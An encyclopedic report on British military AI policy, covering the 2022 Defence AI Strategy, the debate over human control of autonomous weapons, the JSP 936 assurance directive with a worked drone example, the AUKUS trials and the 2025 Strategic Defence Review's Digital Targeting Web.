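# UK military AI: the Defence AI Strategy, the Defence AI Centre and the British position on autonomous weapons

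## The June 2022 strategy and its policy on responsible use

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would normally need human intelligence, such as recognising objects in photographs, predicting when an engine will fail, planning a route or choosing a target. Much of it has little to do with weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD), which runs the British armed forces, divides its uses of AI into military capability, support for operations and decisions, and "back office" work such as recruitment, finance and stock control.

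The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) describes a range of military uses of AI. Defence Intelligence had a system called SPOTTER that searched classified satellite images for particular objects, so that analysts knew where to look first. The Royal Navy was testing three uncrewed minehunting boats that divide the work among themselves after one controller sets the aim of the mission. In May 2021, soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade tried a planning tool that processed data about terrain and surroundings. The MOD calls that trial the first use of AI on a British Army operation, although it took place during an annual exercise. The ministry reports that the tool planned much faster than the human team, with results at least as good.

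The disputed part concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once somebody has activated them. States disagree on the exact definition, and UN documents call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems". According to Article 36 (2023), a British campaign group, sensors gather information, software checks whether it matches a "target profile", and the weapon applies force if it does. A target profile is a coded approximation of a human idea such as "tank" or "incoming missile". The person who launches the weapon does not choose the exact time and place of the attack.

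Specialists usually sort weapons by the human's role in each attack. If a person has to approve each attack, that person is "in the loop". If the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it, the person is "on the loop". A human "out of the loop" does neither, though somebody still decided to launch the weapon and set its limits. Britain's air-launched Brimstone missile, for example, can search an area in flight for a type of target its users chose beforehand.

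Defences against missiles and shells have fired automatically under human supervision for decades without causing much alarm. The Dutch peace organisation PAX explains in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that this is because the users of these systems know roughly where the force will land, they are present and can switch the system off, and the target profile, a projectile in the sky, is simple. Newer weapons may lack some or all of these features.

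### The Defence AI Strategy

The strategy grew out of the Integrated Review of 2021, the government's review of security, defence, development and foreign policy, which treated AI as central to making Britain a "science and technology superpower" by 2030. The review also created the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre (DAIC), which began work in 2022 and promotes and builds AI projects across defence. In *Government must resolve AI ethical issues in the Integrated Review*, an article in The House, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones was expecting the strategy in May 2021, but it did not come out until 15 June 2022. The policy paper that accompanied it still refers in one place to the "Defence AI Strategy 2021".

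The strategy's stated vision is for the MOD to become, in AI, the world's most "effective, efficient, trusted and influential" defence organisation for its size. The MOD explained each adjective but set no measure for any of them. The strategy has four objectives. The first is to make defence "AI ready" through skills, better data and computing. The second is to adopt AI "at pace and scale", starting with mature techniques ("AI Now") while research continues on less certain ones ("AI Next"). The third is to strengthen the British industry and universities that supply defence AI, and the fourth is to shape how the technology develops internationally.

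The MOD wrote that "there is no single overall owner for AI in Defence", and the individual services and business units are responsible for most delivery. Head Office sets policy, and Strategic Command, which looks after capabilities that all the services share, has to make sure the separate efforts work together. A policy team called the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit writes the rules on ethics and acceptable risk, while the DAIC handles research and technical questions. The Second Permanent Secretary, a senior civil servant, and the Vice Chief of the Defence Staff, a senior officer, oversee all of this work. The accompanying policy makes the Second Permanent Secretary responsible for AI ethics but leaves safety with the Permanent Secretary, so a system that harmed someone by behaving unpredictably would presumably concern both.

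Few of the strategy's commitments had a date. The MOD undertook to provide cloud computing for Secret material by the end of 2022 and for more highly classified material by 2024, because operational AI often depends on sensitive data. Every command and function had six months to submit a formal response. A board under the two leaders was to review progress each year and oversee a refresh of the strategy after two years, around mid-2024. The strategy also lists bringing the DAIC to initial operating capability as an immediate priority, though an earlier chapter dates that to April 2022.

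Most of the other commitments have no date. These include a skills framework, a head of the AI profession, a regime for testing and certifying AI systems, a centre to deal with attacks on them, and a rule that all senior leaders must understand the basics of AI. The MOD promised only to look at options for a dedicated AI academy and extra pay for specialists.

The MOD also gave no overall budget for AI, though it cited an American request for $800 million for AI and $1.7 billion for autonomy, and German and French plans worth €3 billion and €1.5 billion respectively. A 2021 defence paper had promised £6.6 billion for research and development over four years, but did not break the figure down in enough detail to show AI's share. The MOD gave sums only for single projects, such as £25 million for the mine-hunting boats. *Strategy paper sets out AI plans for defence* (Say, 2022) reported one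 new contract alongside the launch, worth £7 million, for the Northern Irish company Kainos to run AI experiments. The trade body techUK still welcomed the strategy in *Ministry of Defence publishes Artificial Intelligence Strategy*.

The wording on nuclear weapons is firmer. The MOD promised to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", and encouraged other nuclear states to promise the same. The pledge applies "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", so it leaves room for AI in areas such as early warning or planning. The MOD saw risks there, including escalation at machine speed, but also thought that better modelling might make a miscalculation less likely. The pledge reserves political control for people, but it does not address how much a leader could rely on an AI system's assessment or how long that leader should have to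 question it.

### The five principles of "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible"

The Ministry of Defence set out its rules for using AI in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy statement published on the same day as the strategy. It defines AI as "a family of general-purpose technologies" that can enable machines to do tasks that normally require human or other biological intelligence, especially when the machines have learned those tasks from data. The definition is broad enough to cover both a payroll tool and a missile seeker, and the principles apply to both.

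The approach in "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible" broadly follows the order of the words in its title. The MOD compares AI to electricity. Nobody planning a major system begins by asking whether electricity can be used safely, because engineers deal with that in design, manufacture and service. The MOD argues that project teams should likewise start from what they want to achieve and solve the safety problems as they go. It thought limits set at the outset would be arbitrary and soon out of date. The comparison is a bit generous to AI, since the MOD warns in the same paper that some AI systems behave unpredictably in new surroundings and are hard to interpret, which makes them hard to test and certify.

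The paper lists six problems. AI may behave unpredictably, and biased data may lead to discrimination. Handing decisions to a machine may open a "responsibility gap" between the system and its commander. AI may also change how people behave, or affect other systems, in ways nobody intended. It will change what the armed forces expect of their staff. Finally, the question of human control has to be settled separately for each use.

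Five ethical principles are the MOD's response. The MOD asks the following of each project:

- Human-centricity: assess the effects on people over the system's whole life, good and bad. "People" includes civilians and the targets of attack as well as the MOD's own staff. The principle cuts both ways, since there may be a strong ethical case for using AI where it gives a better outcome.
- Responsibility: settle who answers for each part of the system and who owns each risk, from development to disposal, including parts from outside suppliers. The official who takes on the risk must refuse the system unless satisfied that they can control it to a degree that matches the danger.
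- Understanding: train users in what the system is for, where it should not be used and how it fails. If the inner workings are too opaque to explain, the project must at least be able to audit the system or its outputs.
- Bias and harm mitigation: look for unfair bias and unexpected harm, and reduce them by means such as careful handling of data, performance thresholds and safeguards. The duty continues if the system learns or moves to a new setting.
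- Reliability: show that the system performs as intended within acceptable limits, keep testing it, and protect it from attack.

None of the principles sets a measurable standard. The reliability principle, for instance, does not specify an acceptable error rate for an image classifier. The policy left it to later rules, chiefly the internal directive JSP 936, to turn the principles into duties for project teams.

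The MOD drew up the principles with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body. The CDEI's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) describes the work, which took 18 months and involved more than 100 people from the military, industry and universities, some of them critical of defence. In the CDEI's summary, systems must be "demonstrably safe, reliable, robust and secure", but the MOD's version of the fifth principle omits "safe", perhaps because the MOD treats safety under a separate regime.

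An ethics panel of outside experts and officials also advised. One member was Richard Moyes, the managing director of Article 36. But the panel had no power to make decisions, and the MOD states that the panel took no part in the policy on autonomous weapons.

### The weapons passage

That policy takes up about two pages, one in the main text and one in an annex. The MOD wrote, "We do not rule out incorporating AI within weapon systems", but added that some concepts may prove impossible to deliver safely and responsibly, without naming any. It required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could be real-time supervision or "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters", which means deciding beforehand what the weapon may do.

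The second option matters most because it could permit a weapon that is autonomous in the ordinary sense, with no human in or on the loop once it is flying. An officer could fix the area, the time limit and the type of target, then launch a weapon that nobody can call back. This would still meet the British standard if the MOD judged those limits adequate for the circumstances. The standard forbids weapons that lack appropriate human involvement, at any stage, and the MOD decides case by case what is appropriate.

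In the annex, the MOD says that Britain has no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and no intention of developing them, but it does not define "fully autonomous". From the surrounding sentences, the phrase seems to mean weapons without context-appropriate human involvement. If so, the promise is no stricter than the existing standard, which already requires that involvement. The annex also opposes weapons without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". Many states and campaigners want international law to require "meaningful human control". The MOD has adopted the word "meaningful" but applies it to "involvement", which is a looser term than "control". "Throughout their lifecycle" is ambiguous. It could add duties at the design stage, or it could allow careful design to make up for having no one at the controls.

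The MOD does accept some limits. Weapons must comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and military lawyers review every new weapon under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions (the campaign group takes its name from this article). The MOD also rules out removing human responsibility, whatever the level of autonomy. These limits would stop a weapon that could not be used lawfully, but they don't settle how closely a person must supervise the weapons that are allowed.

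### The argument over "context-appropriate"

The phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" predates the policy. In a House of Lords debate in November 2021, reproduced on the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament (2021), a peer asked whether every decision to take a life would involve a human. The minister did not clearly answer yes or no, but replied that British forces do not use lethal systems "without context-appropriate human involvement".

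Members of the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots responded to the new policy in Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*. They welcomed the government's acceptance that a limit was needed, its use of ethical as well as legal reasons for one, and its decision to drop an older definition of autonomy that they thought belonged to science fiction. But they objected that the new phrase "could mean almost anything". Because the policy did not explain how anyone would assess it, they argued, the public was being told to leave the matter to the military. They also said the policy lacked limits on how long and over how large an area a weapon operates, a requirement that users understand its target profiles, and any view on whether machines may automatically fire on people.

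In a written answer of 4 August 2022, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022), the defence minister Baroness Goldie argued for a flexible standard of human control. She argued that a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may have to detect them and open fire faster than a person can react, and could be lost if someone had to supervise every shot in real time. Safeguards, procedures and technical limits can, in her view, keep a system that reacts this quickly under rigorous human control, as long as it is clear who is responsible and how they exercise that control.

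This is a persuasive argument against one fixed rule for every weapon, but a much weaker defence of leaving the standard undefined, because the ship is close to the easiest case. The target is a missile, the crew are on board, and the system protects a known place, much like the older defences that PAX describes. A weapon that searches a town for fighters has none of these advantages. The MOD could have allowed the ship's system in writing and put tighter conditions on the weapon that searches a town, which is roughly what the campaigners wanted.

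The Bishop of Oxford had asked for an assurance that a human would supervise any decision to kill, and for the government's view of the particular ethical problems of weapons that target people. Goldie did not give that assurance in her reply, in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons* (2022). She acknowledged the concerns in general terms, proposed a compendium of good practice, and rejected a new treaty, saying existing law was enough.

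Lord Clement-Jones then asked how the MOD would explain the phrase to the officers who had to apply it. The MOD replied on 20 September (HL2086, also published in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022) that officials were still exploring how to put the policy into effect, including "further elaboration" of the concept. Meanwhile, the findings of legal reviews would feed into the instructions for each weapon. The framework's central term was therefore still unfinished, at least for weapons, three months after the MOD had told Parliament in the launch announcement (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2022) that the policy set out a "robust controls framework" for all military AI.

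The United Nations Association – UK (UNA-UK), which coordinates the campaign, reviewed the government's answers in *UK Stop Killer Robots*. It agreed that setting limits in advance can be part of meaningful control, so the two sides were closer on the ship example than their language suggests. It objected that the legal reviews are not public, so outsiders cannot see where the MOD draws the line. It suggested asking narrower questions, such as whether users must understand the effects a weapon will have in the specific place where they use it. When asked that question, the MOD replied, in an answer published on Parallel Parliament, that commanders and operators receive training in the "appropriate parameters of use", but did not confirm that they must understand those effects.

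Another outside expert, Professor Christian Enemark, was less critical. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, he found the government oddly uncomfortable with the term "autonomous weapons systems", but thought its idea of context-appropriate involvement might gain some support and was worth working through.

### Advice on extreme risks

Researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, and at two other research centres raised different concerns. They had commented on drafts of the strategy, and they welcomed its promise to consider "extreme and even existential risks". But in their response, *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues doubted that the MOD's existing safety rules, which it planned to keep applying, could establish that modern AI systems were safe.

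Whittlestone and colleagues were also uneasy about speed. The MOD wanted AI "at pace", with some algorithms ready for use within hours, while admitting that it still needed new ways to test them. They asked for patience where testing lagged behind, particularly in weapons and in command and control. They accepted that many decisions would have to be made case by case, but wanted the MOD to set some red lines in advance. This conflicts directly with the electricity comparison and seems the better view for systems whose failures could be sudden and hard to reverse, because by the time a finished weapon proves unsafe, its sponsors have invested money and reputations in it.

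They recommended that the organisation itself use the "three lines" model from private business, in which one group owns and manages a risk, another oversees that work, and a third checks both independently. They also proposed a separate advisory panel on catastrophic risks, with experts in extreme risk and foresight, because spotting such dangers takes different skills from spotting everyday faults. The existing ethics panel was unlikely to fill this role, as it had played no part in the MOD's policy on AI safety.

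## From policy to practice since 2022: the Defence AI Centre, internal rules and AUKUS trials

The June 2022 papers left two large jobs open. The Defence AI Centre (DAIC) took on much of the first, helping the armed forces build and buy AI. The second, turning five broad ethical principles into duties that a project team could follow, took until November 2024, when the MOD published the directive JSP 936.

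### The Defence AI Centre

*The Defence AI Centre*, the Defence Digital blog post that announced the centre's opening, gives it three tasks: to "champion" AI by promoting its use across defence; to "enable" units to adopt AI for themselves by supplying common services, good practice and expertise; and to "innovate" by developing projects and scaling them up. The centre is a federation, with a core team drawn from Defence Digital, which manages the MOD's information technology; the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl); and Defence Equipment and Support, which buys equipment.

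The early projects had little in common. At a "show and tell" in May 2022, teams presented work on uncrewed ground vehicles, language software for defence problems, and drones that approach a target more covertly. The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre later listed a hackathon with robot dogs and a project on whether such dogs could find hidden explosives. Neither account gives a measured result, such as how many devices the dogs found. *Britain unveils details on AI defense programs* (Chuter, 2023) describes two more projects, one tied to a beach-landing exercise and the other to helicopter maintenance. In January 2024 the centre published a Defence AI Playbook, which was meant to demonstrate the breadth of opportunities, according to techUK's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre publishes Defence AI Playbook*. This material is useful for championing AI, but it's hard to tell from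 it whether the centre has changed how the forces work.

The MOD has since reorganised the bodies around the DAIC. techUK's *MOD launches UK Defence Innovation and StratCom renamed* (2025) reported that in July 2025 the MOD transferred the innovation team at Defence Equipment and Support to a new body, UK Defence Innovation. The DAIC belongs to the MOD's Digital Function, which is now part of the National Armaments Director Group, a group that puts buying, science, innovation and support under one leader. Defence Online reported in April 2026 that the group was fully established. The DAIC is therefore much closer in the organisation to the people who sign contracts than it was in 2022.

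The DAIC's most concrete product so far is a testing service for suppliers. The Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, published in November 2025, describes a platform that can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The DAIC developed it with the British company Advai and a government investment fund, building on a Royal Navy project that had compared several suppliers' models. *AI in defence*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, gives the platform's start date as March 2026, the DAIC's target.

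The MOD expects the Arena's automated tests to give the same insight as more intensive reviews in much less time, but it also describes them as a first sift before the fuller testing that precedes deployment. These claims are in tension, and the second is more believable. A common test can rank image classifiers on the same pictures, but it can't show how a tired operator will respond to the top-ranked one's mistakes.

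Programme FRONTIER, a newer scheme, is meant to bring the most advanced AI models into military use. According to techUK's *Defence AI Centre* (2026), the DAIC presented it at an industry day on 17 July 2026 as a multi-year commitment, starting with tools to reduce the MOD's cyber risk. The DAIC wanted products that could be working on MOD networks within months. The Ministry of Defence's *NAD Group appoints new Chief Digital and Information Officer* puts the investment at £100 million and describes FRONTIER as a lasting route for software that supports decisions.

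Both of those 2026 pages still use the name "Defence AI Centre", so the centre does not appear to have been renamed the "Defence AI and Autonomy Centre". That name probably comes from confusion with the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the MOD's separate policy team.

### Whom JSP 936 binds and who answers for it

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, binds all MOD staff who work on or use AI, from the first idea for a system to its disposal. It covers object recognition in surveillance as well as language models in personnel work, but excludes search engines, predictive text and common office tools where the results carry little risk. It applies indirectly to suppliers, because MOD teams must make them demonstrate their competence with evidence.

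In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory duty and "should" marks good practice. A project that cannot meet a compulsory duty may "tailor" the rules if it assesses and manages the extra risk. The cover note calls the directive in many respects "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the tools needed to comply with it did not exist yet.

Each major organisation within the MOD, such as the Army or the Royal Navy, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). Project leads must tell this officer about any medium- or high-risk AI. Once a year the organisation's board sends the Second Permanent Secretary a statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. By October 2025, 17 organisations had a RAISO, including the nuclear weapons establishment AWE and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the MOD's report on these officers,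 explains that they are accountable for whether their organisation has sound procedures. They do not develop, test or certify AI systems, and the people running each project remain responsible for most risks.

### How a project's risk moves upwards

A team rates each use of AI by estimating how likely a harm is and how serious it would be. The rating decides who has to approve the project:

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
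|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The organisation itself, which may delegate |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Severe or critical | The Second Permanent Secretary, or exceptionally ministers |

The level of approval a project needs depends on its residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and work as intended. Residual risk is a reasonable basis for deciding whether to accept a system. It is an odd way to choose who examines the system, because a team that trusts its safeguards too much will rate the risk as low, and the project will then not reach the senior people most likely to question those safeguards.

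The Ministry of Defence requires projects to be referred to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit if they use AI in "kinetic effects", which broadly means the use of physical force, or in novel or contentious roles. The wording of this requirement is ambiguous. It could cover every such project, or only those whose risk already warrants attention at the top of the department.

### A worked example: target recognition on a drone

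Suppose the Army wants a small armed drone whose software picks out enemy armoured vehicles in the camera feed and marks them for an operator, who decides whether to attack. JSP 936 would impose the following duties on the project.

At the proposal stage, the team identifies its RAISO, takes legal advice and carries out an ethical risk assessment. It must list everyone the system could affect, including civilians nearby and the people it targets, and judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms. Because the drone applies force, it falls into the special-attention category. If the team rates the risk as major or higher, it should also record why it wants to use AI when existing technology might be enough.

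The team then defines the "operational design domain", the conditions in which the software is supposed to work. For this drone, it might be daylight, temperate farmland, a set range of heights and a list of vehicle types. The team must set performance targets for those conditions and show that the model meets them, with more confidence where failure would do more damage. JSP 936 contains no minimum accuracy. If human spotters already do the job from the same video, the team must consider whether their standard is still acceptable for the machine.

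The images must be split into three separate sets. Developers train the model on the first and use the second to see whether it has learned enough, and a separate team keeps the third for an independent check. Rare objects may need extra examples. A military ambulance might hardly appear in ordinary footage, yet mistaking one for a troop carrier would be among the worst errors the drone could make. The team has to document where its data came from, partly because an enemy might have tampered with it.

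Testing must cover conditions at and beyond the edges of the design domain. On farmland, testers might try half-hidden vehicles, smoke and decoys. Outside the domain, such as over snow, the drone must behave safely, perhaps by warning the operator that its markings are unreliable. The directive allows for the possibility that nobody can explain why the model marked a particular vehicle. It relies instead on evidence of how the system performs overall, which makes the choice of tests very important.

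The team must also set out where people exercise control and who is accountable in every situation in which the Army intends to use the drone, covering each mode if it has several. The MOD's language on this has shifted since 2022, from meaningful "involvement" to "meaningful human control". But JSP 936 adds that this control comes about "through context-appropriate human involvement", so what counts as control still depends on that flexible standard. For the invented drone, the team would need to show that the operator has the time and information to reject a wrong marking. If the operator approved whatever the software marked, a person would appear in the system diagram, but this would hardly fulfil the purpose of the rule.

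When the drone passes from its developers to the Army, the Army's RAISO must understand and accept the risk of using it. Users need training in its limits, and someone must keep checking the model's performance and whether conditions still match the design domain. If the drone behaves outside acceptable bounds, the Army must withdraw it pending a review at the right level.

A year later the Army sends the drones to a snowy region and retrains the model on new pictures. The team must then test its old abilities as well as its new ones, because learning to recognise tanks in snow may make it worse at recognising them in woodland. Engineers call the extreme form of this "catastrophic forgetting". Users must take part in the testing. Since the setting has changed, the team must also review how people exercise control, and it must repeat the ethical assessment if the change alters the overall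 risk.

Retraining may also depend on what the MOD bought. JSP 936 recommends, but does not require, that contracts deal with access to data and algorithms. Since April 2026 the MOD has sent software and AI through a three-month fast lane, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, whereas contracts worth more than £20 million used to take 6.5 years on average. A shorter process leaves less time to negotiate over access. In *Laying the Groundwork*, MOD organisations reported a "pressing need" for more consistent terms. Without them, the Army in this example could find that only the supplier can retrain the model, at the supplier's price.

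### What the directive leaves to the lawyers, and what outsiders can check

JSP 936 requires legal advice at the start and whenever it becomes relevant, and says the analysis of human and machine roles should supply evidence for legal reviews. It does not set out how to review a new weapon's legality. A separate review under Article 36 of the 1977 protocol must determine whether the drone can distinguish soldiers from civilians well enough to be lawful. A project could therefore meet the directive's requirements on data, testing and accountability but still fail the legal review.

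Outsiders can read the directive with references to internal policies removed. The risk assessment toolkit in its second part is closed to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a set of AI ethics cards made with Dstl. The MOD also keeps no list of systems that comply, because it says compliance depends on how a system does its job rather than on what the job is. That reasoning would not prevent the MOD from publishing how many projects it had rated severe, changed or stopped.

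*Laying the Groundwork* has no such figures. It summarises the annual statements without printing them, and describes the MOD's work on responsible AI as "at a formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a minority were not yet using AI. The report also concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but readers cannot check this. In *Britain's military AI revolution* (2026), Iain Overton of the charity Action on Armed Violence argues that secrecy, reliance on contractors and weak safeguards put human control in doubt.

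People closer to the work have also found the directive hard to apply. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record that the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency briefed outside advisers on their first attempts, and include a warning that "Responsible AI is not free". Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow later went through the requirements one by one and identified eight areas of difficulty, including managing evidence and the interaction between people and AI. According to the summary in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they thought the directive was a sound foundation that still needed better methods and guidance. The DAIC has since published some of that guidance in its 2026 AI Practitioner's Handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as following a system through its life, much as the drone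 example does.

Even simple duties under JSP 936 are difficult to verify. It requires staff to label documents that AI helped to produce, although low-risk office tools are exempt. A freedom of information request showed in November 2026 that the MOD keeps no central record of AI use in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the software produces (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). In a June 2026 letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (Ministry of Defence, 2026), the MOD's leaders had encouraged all personnel to use AI. They also promised to develop the ministry's "legal and ethical framework" for AI and to explore faster ways of evaluating models with the government's AI Security Institute. Both promises suggest that the MOD does not regard JSP 936 as complete.

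### The AUKUS trials

Britain has also tested military AI with allies through AUKUS, its security partnership with Australia and the United States. AUKUS is best known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, but its Pillar II covers other advanced technology, including AI.

The AUKUS partners held their first joint AI trial in April 2023 at Upavon in Wiltshire. Dstl organised it, and more than 70 military, civilian and industry staff took part. The three countries put AI models on a group of drones that together found and tracked military vehicles on the ground in real time. The teams exchanged models between countries and retrained some of them while the drones were flying, and the MOD called both world firsts. The trial showed that the partners could share and update models quickly, but the MOD's announcement gave no detection or false alarm rates, so it is unclear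 how well the models recognised vehicles.

The later rules in JSP 936 also complicate retraining in flight. Under them, a team should test old and new behaviour after each update, which is hard to do properly while the aircraft is in the air. A short automated test might be enough for a drone that only reports what it sees, but it would be much harder to justify for one that attacks.

A later trial, held in South Australia in 2023, tested robotic ground vehicles. British and American vehicles carried out missions while testers used electronic warfare, lasers and interference with satellite navigation against them, to find out where autonomous vehicles fail under enemy attack. This was more demanding than a demonstration in friendly conditions, and probably more useful. The partners announced the trial in early 2024 without publishing failure rates, which is understandable because they would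 help an opponent.

In December 2023 the three AUKUS defence ministers announced that they would use common algorithms on the P-8A, a submarine-hunting patrol aircraft that all three countries fly, to process data from each other's sonobuoys, the floating sensors that aircraft drop into the sea to listen for submarines. Shared software could help crews get through far more sound data than they can now, but the ministers did not report a trial or give any measure of how much better it was at finding submarines. Further real-time AI trials at an American-led exercise in 2024 aimed to shorten the time between detecting a target and responding to it.

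The Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) sets aside £1.5 billion for a "Hybrid Navy", in which crewed ships share a network with uncrewed craft on and below the surface. The AUKUS work on AI could be useful under water. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a submerged drone has to interpret much of what it hears by itself, and the sonobuoy algorithms may be more relevant than the vehicle recognition tried at Upavon. If the drone is armed, poor radio contact also makes it difficult for a person to approve each attack, so the MOD would have to decide what limits to set in advance. If the MOD used an ally's software, JSP 936 would also require it to satisfy itself that the software meets British policy.

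### The Defence Committee's report

MPs had doubts about the pace of this work well before the new spending plans. At an evidence session published by UK Parliament, the chair listed the MOD's many AI bodies, strategies and frameworks and told ministry witnesses that the inquiry kept hearing of a "say-do gap". The Commons Defence Committee's January 2025 report, *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*, argued that the MOD talked about AI as decisive while often treating it as a novelty. It called for faster work on skills, data and computing, and easier access for smaller companies. According to Guidehouse's *Defence AI readiness*, the committee also expected cultural change to take longer than planned and noted that the MOD had missed several targets in its digital strategy.

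On expertise, the government's reply cited central guidance and assurance frameworks that the DAIC was developing with help from other departments and allies. Guidance addresses only part of the complaint, because people still have to understand and apply it. When the MOD's organisations submitted their statements later that year, the Ministry of Defence acknowledged that a shortage of suitably qualified people was the most significant challenge across all of them. Some organisations lacked the knowledge to judge what suppliers were offering, which risked duplicated work and tools that nobody wanted to use. The June 2026 letter promised to update the Defence Skills Framework because of an "urgent need to upskill our people to use AI", four years after the original strategy made skills its first objective.

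## Money and new programmes since the 2025 Strategic Defence Review

In July 2024 a newly elected government asked three outsiders to review all of British defence: the politician Lord Robertson, General Sir Richard Barrons and the foreign policy expert Fiona Hill. The Ministry of Defence published their report, *The Strategic Defence Review 2025*, in June 2025, and ministers accepted all 62 recommendations.

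The 2025 Strategic Defence Review proposed rebuilding the armed forces around AI, whereas the 2022 strategy had aimed to spread AI through the forces more or less as they were. The review called for uncrewed and autonomous systems "in high numbers over the next five years", and suggested a "20-40-40" mix for the Army. About 20% of the Army's equipment would be crewed and would control the rest. Another 40% would be reusable machines, such as drones that survive several missions, and the remaining 40% would be used once, such as shells, missiles and one-way attack drones. The review was more cautious about air combat, where it called for a crewed aircraft at the centre until AI was trusted enough.

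### The deadlines

RUSI's *The Strategic Defence Review and the Challenge of Turning Ambition into Action* points out that the review's targets are mostly to set up institutions and processes. This is also true of its targets for AI and autonomy, with the targeting web as the main exception.

| Recommendation | Deadline | Latest position the MOD has reported |
|---|---|---|
| New bodies for innovation and for early research | December 2025 | UK Defence Innovation began in July 2025; the existing laboratory, Dstl, still leads on research |
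| Uncrewed Systems Centre, initial capability | February 2026 | Design work continued in January 2026; a testing site opened in June |
| Faster buying routes, including three-month contracts for new technology | March 2026 | Launched in April 2026 |
| Options for a sea area where the Navy and industry can test autonomy | April 2026 | No outcome in the 2026 investment plan |
| Digital Warfighter group, a team of specialists who deploy with ordinary units | July 2026 | Work "underway" on 30 June 2026 |
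| Secret Cloud, first usable version | 2026 | Due "later in 2026", as of 30 June |
| Digital Targeting Web | 2027 | Full capability planned for 2030–35 |
| Automation of 20% of personnel, finance and commercial work | July 2028 | In progress |
| Protected AI investment fund | None | £100 million over four years |

The MOD has clearly met only a few of these. It set up UK Defence Innovation early, created the AI fund, and plans to spend 12% of its equipment procurement budget on novel technology in 2026/27, above the reviewers' minimum of 10%. It introduced the new buying routes about a month late.

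It is harder to judge whether the MOD met the February deadline for the Uncrewed Systems Centre's "initial capability". In January 2026 the defence minister Luke Pollard said, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Uncrewed Systems* (2026), that the MOD had agreed the centre's purpose but would work on its design, structure and outputs throughout the year. The drone testing site in Swindon opened in June. The MOD may have met the deadline if "initial capability" means a team with an agreed job, but the centre was four months late if it means a place where the forces can test drones.

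The Secret Cloud has the worst record of delay. In 2022 the MOD promised cloud computing for Secret material by the end of that year, so even a version delivered in December 2026 would be four years late.

An MP asked in March 2026 how many of the 62 recommendations the government had implemented. Seven weeks later, in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Strategic Defence Review* (2026), Pollard reported "significant progress" and listed examples. The government had promised a Defence Investment Plan (DIP) for autumn 2025 but did not publish it until 30 June 2026, so for a year the MOD had a list of accepted recommendations without a full spending plan.

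### One target through the Digital Targeting Web

The reviewers made the Digital Targeting Web the MOD's "single digital mission". They hoped that one concrete goal would force the services to fix their data and networks, which earlier programmes had failed to do. The web is supposed to connect "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors". Sensors, such as satellites and ships' radars, gather information. Effectors, such as missiles, drones and cyber operations, act on the target. In principle, any sensor could pass a target to any effector, whichever service owns them.

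Suppose an enemy rocket launcher is hiding at the edge of a wood in Estonia, within range of British troops. The MOD describes the web only in outline, but its list of components suggests roughly this sequence:

1. **Detection (AI).** A satellite photographs the wood. Software searches the image and marks one shape as a probable launcher.
2. **Identification (a person, with AI's help).** An analyst checks the mark against other evidence, such as radio signals, and decides whether it really is a launcher and whose it is.
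3. **Sharing (software).** Mapping software fixes the position, and the Secret Cloud carries it to every headquarters and unit that might need it.
4. **Options (AI).** A planning tool compares the means within reach, perhaps an F-35, an artillery battery and an attack drone, by speed, chance of success and danger to people nearby.
5. **Decision (a person).** A commander with legal advice approves an option, asks for another look or calls the attack off.
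6. **Strike (a person, AI or both).** A gun crew fires, or a drone flies to the spot. Some drones could use their own image recognition to find the launcher again.
7. **Assessment (AI, then a person).** Software compares pictures from before and after, and the commander decides whether to strike again.

Step 5 contains an important uncertainty because the Strategic Defence Review does not define a "decider". Its introduction refers to "military systems making decisions at machine-speed", but its passage on the Army's system refers to "machine-speed decision support", which implies that the machine advises rather than decides. The MOD's 2022 standard, context-appropriate human involvement, still applies, but it allows an officer to set limits in advance instead of approving each strike, so the "decider" against incoming missiles might be a rule written beforehand.

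Step 2 gets less attention than it should. The Ministry of Defence says the web gives commanders speed and choice in deciding "how to degrade or destroy an identified target". This assumes the identification is correct. A network can share a wrong report within seconds, just as it does a correct one, and a distant commander may see only a symbol on a map, with no indication of how doubtful the original report was.

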